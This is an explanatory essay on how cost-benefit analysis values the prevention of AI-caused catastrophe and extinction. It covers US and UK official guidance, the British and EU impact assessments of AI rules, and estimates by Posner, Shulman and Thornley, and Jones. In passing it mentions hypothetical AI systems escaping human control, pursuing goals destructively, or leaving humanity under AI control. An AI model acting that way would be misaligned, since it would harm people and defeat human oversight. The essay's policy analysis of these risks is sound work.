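The main argument for national scope is that citizens elect the government, fund it and obey its rules, and they expect it to look after them. Some commenters on the 2023 draft argued that agencies' statutes don't allow them to regulate for the benefit of foreigners. OMB answered that limits on what an agency may consider when setting a standard can differ from limits on what it may publish in an analysis.

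The mandate is a good reason for a government to build hospitals at home before building them abroad, but a weaker reason to ignore deaths that its own companies cause in other countries. A government that lets a developer release a dangerous system is allowing harm to foreigners rather than merely declining to help them. Special duties to citizens could justify giving foreigners less weight, but leaving foreigners out of the total gives them no weight at all.

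Some commenters also argued that foreigners pay almost none of the cost of American rules. OMB replied that foreigners own shares in American firms and make some of the goods that the rules affect. It wanted agencies to treat costs and benefits alike, so an analysis that counted benefits to people abroad would generally have to count their compliance costs too. Leaving out both foreign costs and foreign benefits can also help a safety rule pass. If foreign shareholders bore a fifth of the $5 billion, the cost to Americans would be $4 billion, and the one-in-a-million rule would pass because its benefits to Americans are $4.4 billion.

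Both sides appeal to reciprocity. A country that counts foreigners may persuade other governments to do the same, which would benefit its own citizens. If the American rule led others to adopt measures that cut the risk by another one in a million, US residents would gain a further $4.4 billion. A 13 percent chance of that response would be enough to cover the rule's full cost. An agency could arguably include this gain even under the 2003 wording, because it goes to Americans.

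But other governments might do less once the United States had acted. A group of business organisations told OMB that, because of this incentive to free-ride, action by one government rarely leads others to act. Another group of commenters wanted agencies to credit only binding agreements. Blomquist, the peer reviewer, accepts in *Advice on Guidance* that using a global value to encourage international agreements can have a positive effect, but he considers negotiation and compliance uncertain and wants the main analysis to cover citizens and residents within the country's borders. OMB declined to say whether reciprocity or free-riding is more common and told agencies to assess each case. That is reasonable, since the likely response of other governments is a factual matter, but whether a foreigner's death should count when no other government responds is an ethical question that such an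 assessment can't settle.

### Income weights

Most cost-benefit analyses count a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. An income weight makes a dollar count for more if it goes to someone poor:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^ε

The reference is a typical income. For people alive at the same time, ε plays the role that μ plays in the Ramsey rule. If ε is zero, every weight is 1.

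OMB's 2023 default for ε was 1.4, which gives someone with half the reference income a weight of 2.6. Febrizio and colleagues note that agencies still had to publish traditionally weighted estimates, and could not treat the income-weighted version as primary if it was less informative. The 2003 circular sets no income weights. Britain has used an ε of 1.3, and Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both ε and μ, which would lower the weight at half the reference income from 2.5 to 2.4. Strictly, the formula gives extra weight to the poorer person's pounds, though Freeman and Groom describe it as extra weight on her wellbeing.

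Whether departments use the weights at all matters more than which of these figures they choose. Freeman and Groom found that British departments use the weights inconsistently, and recommend using them routinely.

In the worked case, the weight on the cost depends on who pays it. If the developers pass the $5 billion on to customers with half the reference income, the weighted cost at an ε of 1.4 is $13.2 billion, slightly more than the undiscounted benefit. If shareholders with twice the reference income pay it instead, the weighted cost is $1.9 billion.

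These calculations don't weight the benefit by income, because using a single VSL for everyone already adjusts for income. Richer people will pay more for safety, so using $13 million for everyone raises the figure for the poor and lowers it for the rich. Adding an income weight would adjust for income twice. The table assumes that willingness to pay is proportional to income and sets ε at 1.4.

| Income | Own willingness to pay per death avoided | The same, with income weight | Single VSL, with income weight |
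|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference | $6.5 million | $17 million | $34 million |
| Reference | $13 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| Twice the reference | $26 million | $9.9 million | $4.9 million |

The third column is consistent, but it values poor people's lives above rich people's. The two adjustments would cancel exactly only if ε were 1, or if willingness to pay rose by 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Officials who want every life to count equally can use a single VSL without weighting it, but they would then be applying different principles to deaths and money.

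A single VSL can also harm poorer people, even though it is meant to treat everyone equally. The rule in the worked case costs about $15 per resident, and the single VSL values the cut in each person's risk at $38. Someone with a quarter of the reference income would pay less than $10 for that cut. If the rule costs her the full $15, she is worse off in her own judgement, even though the analysis records a gain. This objection no longer applies if richer people pay, which is one reason to report who bears the cost.

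### People who would never exist

Official guidance covers future generations. In 2023 OMB told agencies to extend an analysis far enough to include effects that could change its conclusion. A group of state attorneys general tried to persuade OMB to limit predictions centuries ahead, but failed. In a footnote, OMB suggested that the analysis of a rule to prevent a catastrophe might include long-run effects on future generations "who would be affected by the catastrophic event".

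That phrase fits people who would be born into a ruined world, but it is much less clear that it covers people who would never be born because humanity had ended. Britain's approach has a similar gap. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* treats effects more than 50 years away as transfers of wealth between generations, but after extinction no later generation would exist to receive anything. The VSL doesn't cover these people either, because it applies to deaths. If an engineered virus painlessly made everyone infertile, humanity would die out without any early deaths, and an analyst who multiplied early deaths by the VSL would value preventing this at zero.

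Assigning zero value to lives that never begin is a position in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Jan Narveson defended a version of it in the 1970s. He argued that we should make people happy but that creating more happy people is morally neutral, because someone who never exists misses nothing and has no complaint.

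Ordinary policy seems to fit this view. Health departments don't count the births that contraception prevents as a cost, and few people think they should. The main alternative, the total view, adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and its implications can be hard to accept. For example, it ranks a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living above a smaller population in which everyone flourishes.

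Yet neutrality is harder to defend when the harm is extinction. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only deaths count, the second is about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human history.

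John Broome has argued that neutrality also leads to a logical difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, and so leaves it exactly as good, then having no child is exactly as good as each of the other two options. Those two must then be equally good, but the child is better off in one of them. Defenders of neutrality can reply that having no child is not exactly as good as the other two options and can't be ranked against them. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't justify entering a zero in a cost-benefit total, because that would treat the options as exactly equal.

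Governments don't apply Narveson's view consistently either. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive a century later would not have existed without it. Officials still count the policy's effect on those people's incomes. They care how well off later generations will be, whoever those people are, but assign no value to whether later generations exist at all.

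An agency could count part of the loss without settling the philosophical questions. Many living people would pay something to help humanity continue, beyond what they would pay for their own safety. Cost-benefit analysis can include that amount, although wage studies don't measure it. In a passage on the environment, Freeman and Groom suggest handling irreversible losses such as extinction with real options methods, which put a value on keeping choices open. But those methods also need a value for whatever would be lost.

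### Which rule matters most

If the world's population stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived to 80, about 100 million people would be born each year, and extinction would prevent all those births. The last three rows of the table count each prevented birth like a death, discounted by how many years after the disaster it would have happened. The yearly discount rate combines pure time preference with the chance that something else ends humanity first. None of the figures is discounted for the time between today and the disaster.

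| Who counts | Value of a 0.1-point cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| UK residents, at the British value of £1.8 million | $0.16 trillion |
| US residents, at $13 million | $4.4 trillion |
| Everyone alive, with VSLs proportional to income | $25 trillion |
| The same, with income weights at an ε of 1.4 | $199 trillion |
| Everyone alive, at $13 million | $107 trillion |
| Everyone alive and future lives, discounted at 3 percent | $151 trillion |
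| Everyone alive and future lives, discounted at 0.5 percent | $373 trillion |
| Everyone alive and future lives, discounted at 0.1 percent | $1,400 trillion |

At the usual official discount rates, geographic scope affects the estimate more than the other choices about who is counted. If everyone has the same VSL, counting all people alive instead of only US residents multiplies the estimate by 24, an increase that a 108-year delay in the disaster would cancel at a 3 percent discount rate. Scaling VSLs to income reduces that multiplier to about 6. Adding future lives multiplies the global estimate by 1.4 at a rate of 3 percent and by 3.5 at 0.5 percent, the Treasury's value for pure time preference.

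For anyone who rejects pure time preference and expects humanity to last a long time if it survives AI, counting future lives matters more than widening the scope from Americans to everyone alive. If every life is given the same value of a statistical life, this holds when pure time preference and the remaining extinction hazard add up to less than about 0.05 percent a year. With no pure time preference and a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the lives that never begin would outweigh the deaths by 125 to one.

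## What government assessments of AI rules do when the risk has no agreed probability

An analyst can't value a safety rule without a figure for how much it lowers the chance of a disaster, even after deciding whose deaths count, what each is worth and how steeply to discount them. The worked case assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage point. The British government and the European Commission had no agreed figure when they assessed real AI rules, and neither put a monetary value on avoiding an AI catastrophe. Both assessments predate most rules for frontier AI, so they are limited evidence of official practice.

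### The British assessment of 2023

In March 2023 the UK government proposed that existing regulators should apply a common set of principles to AI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares this option with a looser and a stricter one over ten years, using the 3.5 percent discount rate then in the Green Book.

| Option | Costs | Benefits with a money value | Net result | Expected reduction in harm |
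|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles with no legal duty to follow them | £203 million | £36 million | −£168 million | low |
| Regulators have a duty to consider the principles (preferred) | £387 million | £36 million | −£351 million | medium |
| A central AI regulator with binding rules | £7,567 million | £57 million | −£7,510 million | high |

The costs include the time companies spend on compliance, the profits they lose and the regulators' own work. The only benefit in the totals is extra profit for AI companies. The department expected people to buy more AI products and share more data if they trusted the technology more.

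To estimate that benefit, the department assumed that the preferred option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It counted 40 percent of the rise as relevant to people's sense of risk, then multiplied by 0.12, a coefficient from a study of online shopping, to get the increase in people's intention to buy. With AI revenues of £11.2 billion and a profit margin of 10 percent, the benefit comes to £2.7 million in 2023. The department acknowledged that it had no data for some steps, including how much people trusted AI to begin with.

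The department also worked through an example of a harm, workplace discrimination, that it left out of the totals. An earlier study had put the cost of this discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of it, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10 percent less likely, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. That is almost three times the benefit in the totals, though the department couldn't establish what period the £127 billion covered. An estimate for a catastrophe would likewise multiply the size of the loss by the chance that AI causes it and by the share of that chance that regulation removes. The evidence for each number would be weaker, though the evidence for the trust calculation was not strong either.

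The department described a risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation from artificial general intelligence (AI that can work in any field that requires human-level intelligence) when explaining why the government should act. Someone might program such a system to do something devastating, or the system might find a destructive way to reach a beneficial goal. The department classed this danger as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the maker and the buyer, and said it was "prudent and sensible" to prepare to regulate it. Economists normally want a cost-benefit analysis to include externalities, but this analysis gives no figure for the danger.

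The discount rate hardly mattered here. The calculation covered only ten years, over which a 3.5 percent rate reduces a benefit by less than a third, and the department had no distant benefit to discount. Even if it had put a monetary value on a disaster, the calculation would have excluded one in year 11.

### The European Commission's assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission assessed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, before proposing it in 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, published the draft assessment's tables of costs and benefits. A company would pay €6,000 to €7,000 per AI application to meet the requirements, up to €7,500 more to verify compliance, and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs.

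The Commission estimated that compliance costs for all high-risk applications together would be €100 million to €500 million in 2025. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, far less than a frontier model. These are costs per application or for a single year, so they involve no discounting.

The benefits table has no amounts. The Commission marked higher trust and wider use of AI as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone could calculate them with much more data or many more assumptions. It marked "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", which it defined as impossible to calculate. Its example was the value of avoiding rights violations.

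That claim is reasonable for rights but less so for safety. The Commission uses money values for deaths in other analyses, but it had no estimate of how many deaths and injuries the Act would prevent. By its own definitions, safety belonged with the benefits that someone could calculate given more data or assumptions.

The board rejected the first draft in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. Both times, it pressed the Commission to explain its cost estimates and to consider whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. It did not ask for a figure for the benefits in either published opinion. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the Commission relied on a supporting study for its cost estimates but excluded some of the study's cost categories.

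The Act that became law in 2024 also places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added these duties during negotiations, so the 2021 assessment doesn't cover the part of the law most relevant to catastrophe.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) then proposed simplifying how the Act takes effect, partly by postponing its duties for high-risk systems. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's estimated savings "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that other effects could outweigh them. A wider review of the cumulative impact of EU digital laws will come later, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

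### Measures that need no assessment

Some AI measures never reach this stage. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 covers only regulations that federal agencies write. It doesn't cover state laws, voluntary agreements between the government and AI companies, or presidential orders to federal agencies, though it may cover the rules that agencies write to carry out those orders.

The order also exempts rules that concern military or foreign affairs, but not rules on exporting non-defence goods. Under the order's wording, then, an export control on commercial AI chips is not automatically exempt.

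### Break-even analysis

OMB's 2003 circular gives American agencies a fallback for important benefits that they can't quantify, called break-even or threshold analysis. The agency asks how small the benefit could be before the rule's costs exceeded it.

In the worked case, the rule must prevent about 385 expected deaths to cover its cost. For a disaster that would kill 1 million people, the rule breaks even before discounting if it cuts the chance of the disaster by about 0.04 percentage point, or 1 in 2,600. Discounting raises the reduction needed.

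| Disaster in | Cut needed at 3 percent | Cut needed at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.05 points | 0.08 points |
| 30 years | 0.09 points | 0.29 points |
| 100 years | 0.74 points | 33 points |

Officials can use these figures without agreeing on an exact probability. At a 3 percent discount rate, a minister who believes the rule would cut the risk of a disaster ten or thirty years away by at least 0.1 percentage points can approve it without deciding whether the true reduction is 0.1 or 1 point. The bottom right figure shows how much the discount rate can matter. At 7 percent, a rule against a disaster a century away can't pay for itself unless the disaster is at least 33 percent likely without the rule.

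The method suits homeland security because nobody has a reliable probability for the next terrorist attack. One American rule required travellers entering by land from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or a similarly secure document. Analysts at the RAND Corporation used a commercial model of terrorism risk to estimate expected losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. They calculated that the rule would cover its cost if it reduced those losses by 7 to 13 percent. If the true losses were half as large, the rule would have to reduce them by 14 to 26 percent.

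The break-even calculation spared the RAND analysts from estimating how well the rule would work, but they still needed an estimate of the underlying danger. For AI, an analyst may know neither, and the two have to be considered together. The next table splits the undiscounted threshold of 0.04 points into these two factors.

| Share of the risk that the rule removes | Chance of the disaster needed without the rule |
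|---|---|
| Half | 0.08 percent |
| One tenth | 0.4 percent |
| One hundredth | 3.8 percent |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent should support the rule if it removes a tenth of the risk but not if it removes a hundredth. The table shows that doubts about whether a rule would work matter as much as doubts about how likely a disaster is, although people who argue about AI policy often concentrate on the likelihood. Officials may find it easier to investigate whether a rule would work, for example by checking whether developers could evade it.

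Break-even analysis is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If the disaster would kill all 340 million residents, the $5 billion rule breaks even if it cuts the probability by only about one in a million. Hardly anyone could show that a proposed rule falls short of that, so a useless rule would pass as easily as a good one. For such a low threshold to be useful, an agency would first need evidence that the rule reduces the risk at all.

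Judging rules one at a time can also lead a government to count the same risk repeatedly. For their benefits to cover their costs, twenty rules like the one in the worked case would together have to cut the chance of disaster by about 0.77 percentage points. If the total chance is only 0.5 percent, no more than 13 of them could meet that test, even if each looks plausible alone.

### When nobody can assign a probability

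Economists distinguish ordinary risk, where the analyst knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight), where some possible outcomes have no meaningful probability or nobody has thought of them. Freeman and Groom give catastrophic AI disruption as a possible example. They call discounting "toothless" in such cases because there are no probabilities to weight the outcomes by.

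They suggest a different kind of welfare analysis, such as one based on minimax regret. Regret is the gap between how well a choice turns out and how well the best available choice would have turned out. The analyst finds the largest possible regret for each option, then picks the option with the smallest one. This requires a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities.

An analyst applying this method to the worked case considers two possibilities. If the rule would have prevented the disaster, a government that rejects it saves $5 billion and loses lives worth $13 trillion. If the rule would have made no difference, a government that adopts it wastes $5 billion. The largest regret is far smaller with the rule, so under this method the government should adopt it. That holds even if the rule costs $6 trillion, because the method ignores how unlikely the disaster is.

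The recommendation can also reverse if the analyst adds one more scenario. Suppose the rule might delay a medical discovery that would have saved 2 million lives, worth $26 trillion. Rejecting the rule then has the smaller maximum regret. Without probabilities, the analyst can't give a far-fetched scenario less weight than a realistic one, so whoever chooses the scenarios largely decides the result. Freeman and Groom consider such techniques theoretically robust but very complex and "largely untested in practice".

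Another approach is real options analysis. A rule that let a government halt the release of a dangerous model would have value because it would keep choices open, and that value would rise with uncertainty. The 2026 Green Book warns that the method usually requires probabilities for different scenarios and can make the results look more accurate than they are. Freeman and Groom reply that an ordinary present value needs probabilities too. The same doubts therefore apply to the standard calculation.

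Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to accept claims of Knightian uncertainty only in very limited cases, because they think people often make such claims to avoid estimates that are merely difficult. Some AI risks are probably just difficult to estimate, while others probably do involve Knightian uncertainty. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, an analyst can start from past cyberattacks and blackouts. There are no past cases of a highly capable system escaping human control and killing most of humanity, and experts' estimates of that risk depend heavily on how they imagine such a system.

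Even so, experts who disagree still provide information. If their estimates imply that a rule would cut the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, every estimate is above the undiscounted threshold of 0.04 percentage points, and the exact figure doesn't affect the decision. If the estimates run from 0.001 to 1, the decision depends on who is right. The analyst can then at least tell a minister what the experts disagree about, which is more useful than saying that the benefit can't be quantified. Some academic economists have gone further and supplied their own probabilities.

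### Whether a missing number counts as zero

An empty cell in a cost-benefit table affects the total in the same way as a zero, but official guidance tells readers not to interpret it as one. OMB's 2003 circular warns that net benefits can be misleading when important effects lack a monetary estimate. The 2023 draft also warned about relying on "a materially incomplete monetized" analysis. Febrizio and colleagues note that OMB removed this warning from the final version and kept a milder one, which said that such an analysis might not adequately summarise each option's net benefits.

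How much unpriced benefits affect a decision depends on the officials who read the table. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*, a critical account by an American advocacy group, describes a 2001 case in which officials treated missing numbers much like zeros. Cooling systems at power plants kill fish, and EPA had a dollar value only for the fish that people would otherwise have caught and sold, which were less than 20 percent of the total. EPA cited the benefits it couldn't price to support a fairly strict standard. By the group's account, the White House's regulatory office made EPA adopt a weaker option that had smaller benefits but larger net benefits in dollars.

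OMB's draft of the 2003 circular would have explicitly limited such arguments. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes a passage in which OMB said that effects without numbers could tip a decision but shouldn't serve as "trump cards", especially where the measured net benefits overwhelmingly favoured one option. This is a sensible guard against agencies that use vague benefits to justify anything, but it suits catastrophic risk poorly because it limits an unmeasured benefit according to the size of the measured ones. If an agency couldn't put a number on the benefit in the worked case, the measured result would be a loss of $5 billion whether the disaster threatened a thousand people or everyone.

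The British government gave weight to benefits it had not monetised. On the monetised figures alone, doing nothing was its best option, and the loosest form of regulation came second. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology preferred an option that cost £184 million more than the loosest regulation and had the same monetised benefits. It must have thought the extra clarity for businesses and the greater reduction in harm were worth at least that much.

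The same reasoning applies to the strict option that the department rejected. Its net cost was £7.2 billion higher than the preferred option's, which equals the value of preventing roughly 4,000 deaths at the British figure of about £1.8 million each. If the options differed only in the chance of a disaster killing 1 million people within the ten years, rejecting the strict one would imply that it reduced that chance by less than 0.4 percentage points more than the preferred option did. That may well be true, and the department also had other reasons, such as the complexity of setting up a new regulator. But ministers never had to defend the 0.4-point figure, because a table that rates the reduction in harm as "medium" or "high" doesn't show it.

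Failing to put a monetary value on a rule's benefits is most harmful when a government is repealing or postponing the rule. Suppose a safety rule costs companies €500 million a year and prevents harm that nobody has valued. When officials adopt the rule, their assessment shows a loss of €500 million a year, and they have to argue that the unvalued benefits justify it. If their successors propose to abolish it, the same method shows a gain of €500 million a year, and anyone who wants to keep the rule has to make that argument instead. Both assessments would show these figures even if the rule prevented harm worth ten times its cost.

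## Academic estimates that apply official values to AI catastrophe

A few academics have supplied the numbers that the British government and the European Commission left out. They combine official values for a prevented death, and sometimes an official discount rate, with their own estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would help. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) argues that American cost-benefit analysis has largely missed catastrophic risk, more for procedural reasons than because of shortcomings in its methods.

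### The calculation for all US residents

At $13 million per death, cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point is worth $4.4 trillion to US residents alone. If the danger is ten years away, the present value is $3.3 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate and $2.2 trillion at 7 percent.

Switching between OMB's two discount rates therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 1.5, while switching between the US health department's lowest and highest VSLs changes it by a factor of 3.3. Replacing the assumed 0.1 point with 0.01 or 1 would change it tenfold. For an extinction risk within the next decade or so, the discount rate matters less than the VSL, and both matter less than the probability and the effect of the measure.

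### Posner's early attempt

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, tried this kind of calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Parson's 2007 review, *The Big One*, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress. He applied his method to asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and particle collider accidents.

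Posner used break-even analysis in reverse. He divided a government's yearly spending to avoid a disaster by the money value of the losses, which gives the yearly probability at which spending would equal the expected loss. In a Washington talk reported by Reason, he applied this to a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans. He used $7 million per death and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. Federal spending of $2 billion a year then implies a yearly probability of 2 in a million. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, so he concluded that the government should spend more.

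Parson objects that Posner's comparison leaves out whether the spending works. Suppose spending 1 percent more lowers the probability by *a* percent. The best amount to spend is then *a* × probability × loss, so Posner's comparison is exact only if *a* is 1. If nothing can reduce a risk, *a* is zero and the government should spend nothing on it, however large the loss.

Posner also departed from standard values. For probabilities of death below one in a million, he cut the value of a life to $50,000. An asteroid that killed everyone would then cost $600 trillion, even after he doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future people. A smaller, more likely asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion, five times as much as extinction, because he valued those lives at $2 million each. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Even when the value of a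 life is constant, people pay less to remove a smaller risk, so there is no need to lower that value as well.

Posner's collider example shows how easily such results can change. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he put the benefits at $250 million a year, a figure he said he had "plucked" out of the air. On Parson's account, that made the collider worth $400 million before counting the risk. A 1 in 10 million yearly chance of destroying the Earth adds an expected loss of about $500 million, so the project fails the cost-benefit test. At 1 in 500 million, the upper limit estimated at the European laboratory CERN, the expected loss is $10 million and the project passes. Using a conventional VSL would multiply that loss by 40 to 100 and could make the project fail again.

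### A $400 billion programme

In their 2024 working paper *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit rules already justify far more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

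Their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. His AI figure combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance that it would then lead to catastrophe. Together the three risks come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. An American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

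Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the programme would avoid at least 181,500 expected American deaths. They value each death avoided at $7 million, the bottom of the US transport department's range for 2021, and use a 7 percent discount rate. They also assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and that the benefits arrive only at the end of the decade. Even so, the benefits are worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if only they were counted.

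Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the larger cut in risk, the size of which does not come from any official guidance.

The proposed measures add up to about $320 billion, of which almost $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The result for the whole programme is therefore little evidence of whether the AI part is worthwhile. On the same cautious inputs, $10 billion pays for itself if it cuts the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That is about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for a decade, so if Ord is even roughly right, the AI part needs to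 remove only a very small share of that risk to be worthwhile.

Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures without relying on unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost. They can't make the same argument for the AI measures because no comparable AI disaster has occurred.

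They would also let governments count what living people will pay for a moral cause, including humanity's survival. The US Justice Department set a precedent when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If every American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

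### How much is worth spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large the spending should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who gives up some consumption now to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is here the risk of extinction (elsewhere it stands for pure time preference), and V is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. This is Posner's comparison with Parson's missing term added. The VSL enters through V. American agencies use about $10 million, and yearly consumption is about $56,000 per person, so V is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

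In the full model, the danger comes after ten years. The baseline risk is 1 percent, and half of it cannot be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
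| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 percent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 percent |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 percent |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the VSL, the timing and the effect of spending. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

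These shares look too high by Jones's own figures. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Jones calculates that removing the whole of a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, and this spending removes only a third of that risk. The March 2025 draft appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

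If the full cost is included, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP when the risk is 10 percent, not 1 percent, and 8.3 percent when the risk is 5 percent. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. In the published version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That could be right, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in the draft's baseline.

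### Official and chosen inputs

The next table separates the official inputs from those that the academics chose.

| Input | Shulman and Thornley | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| VSL | $7 million to $11.8 million, official | $10 million, rounded from official values |
| Discount rate | 7 and 3 percent, official | 1 percent, his choice |
| Risk over ten years | 1.85 percent from three sources, based on Ord | 1 percent from AI, his choice |
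| Effect of spending | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 or 0.5 points, their judgement | a year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk, his choice |
| Who counts | US residents | people alive today |

The two studies differ most on how much spending would reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $400 billion would cut it by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to cut it by at least 20 times as much, and by 100 times as much on their better estimate. Some of that gap may be real, because their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, where a government can buy known defences such as vaccines and protective equipment. But neither study measures the effect of AI safety spending.

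Shulman and Thornley defend their figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to grasp but adds no evidence for it. On their most cautious inputs, the programme as a whole breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if the true effect were half their estimate.

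Jones deals with the same problem by varying the effect of spending across his simulations. This shows how much the answer depends on that effect, but the range of effects is also his choice.

### Where the probabilities come from

Critics can fairly call these probabilities invented. Shulman and Thornley reply that they don't need exact figures, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. They also point to other evidence, such as nuclear near-misses and trends in AI capabilities. This reply works better for their proposed $10 billion of AI spending, which a small reduction in risk would justify, than for spending several percent of GDP. On the corrected version of Jones's baseline, spending that much is right if the risk is 5 percent but wasteful if it is 1 percent.

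Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley warn that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Jones's simulations give equal weight to every risk between 0 and 2 percent, which implies only a 5 percent chance that the true risk is below 0.1 percent. A sceptic who thinks the risk is probably below 0.1 percent would reject that assumption. In an article for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

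These sources also don't always measure the risk of death. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, even one that could leave billions of people alive under the control of AI systems. Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's whole 10 percent as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. That probably overstates the number of deaths, and the VSL doesn't include the harm of losing control of the future.

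### Stretching the VSL

A cut of 0.1 percentage point in the risk of death is still small enough for the value of a statistical life (VSL) to apply. At $13 million per death, it is worth $13,000 per resident, which is a large sum, but many people could pay it over several years. Jones's 1 percent is close to the point where the VSL starts to overstate what people would pay.

Shulman and Thornley also test their result against a threshold that researchers often use to judge American medical treatments, $50,000 per year of healthy life. That figure dates from the 1990s, and updating it for inflation and growth gives more than $100,000. At $100,000, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost. At $50,000, the programme as a whole costs more than it is worth, though they believe many of its parts would still be worth their cost. A much lower value per life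 therefore weakens their argument but does not defeat it, and the case for the AI part is least affected because that part costs so little.

Other critics think the VSL gives extinction too little weight. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently and might accept less risk of extinction. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further by treating permanent, complete destruction as an infinite harm. Any chance of it would then outweigh every finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis would no longer apply. But if both building advanced AI and forgoing it carry some chance of extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, and the argument gives no basis for choosing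 between them.

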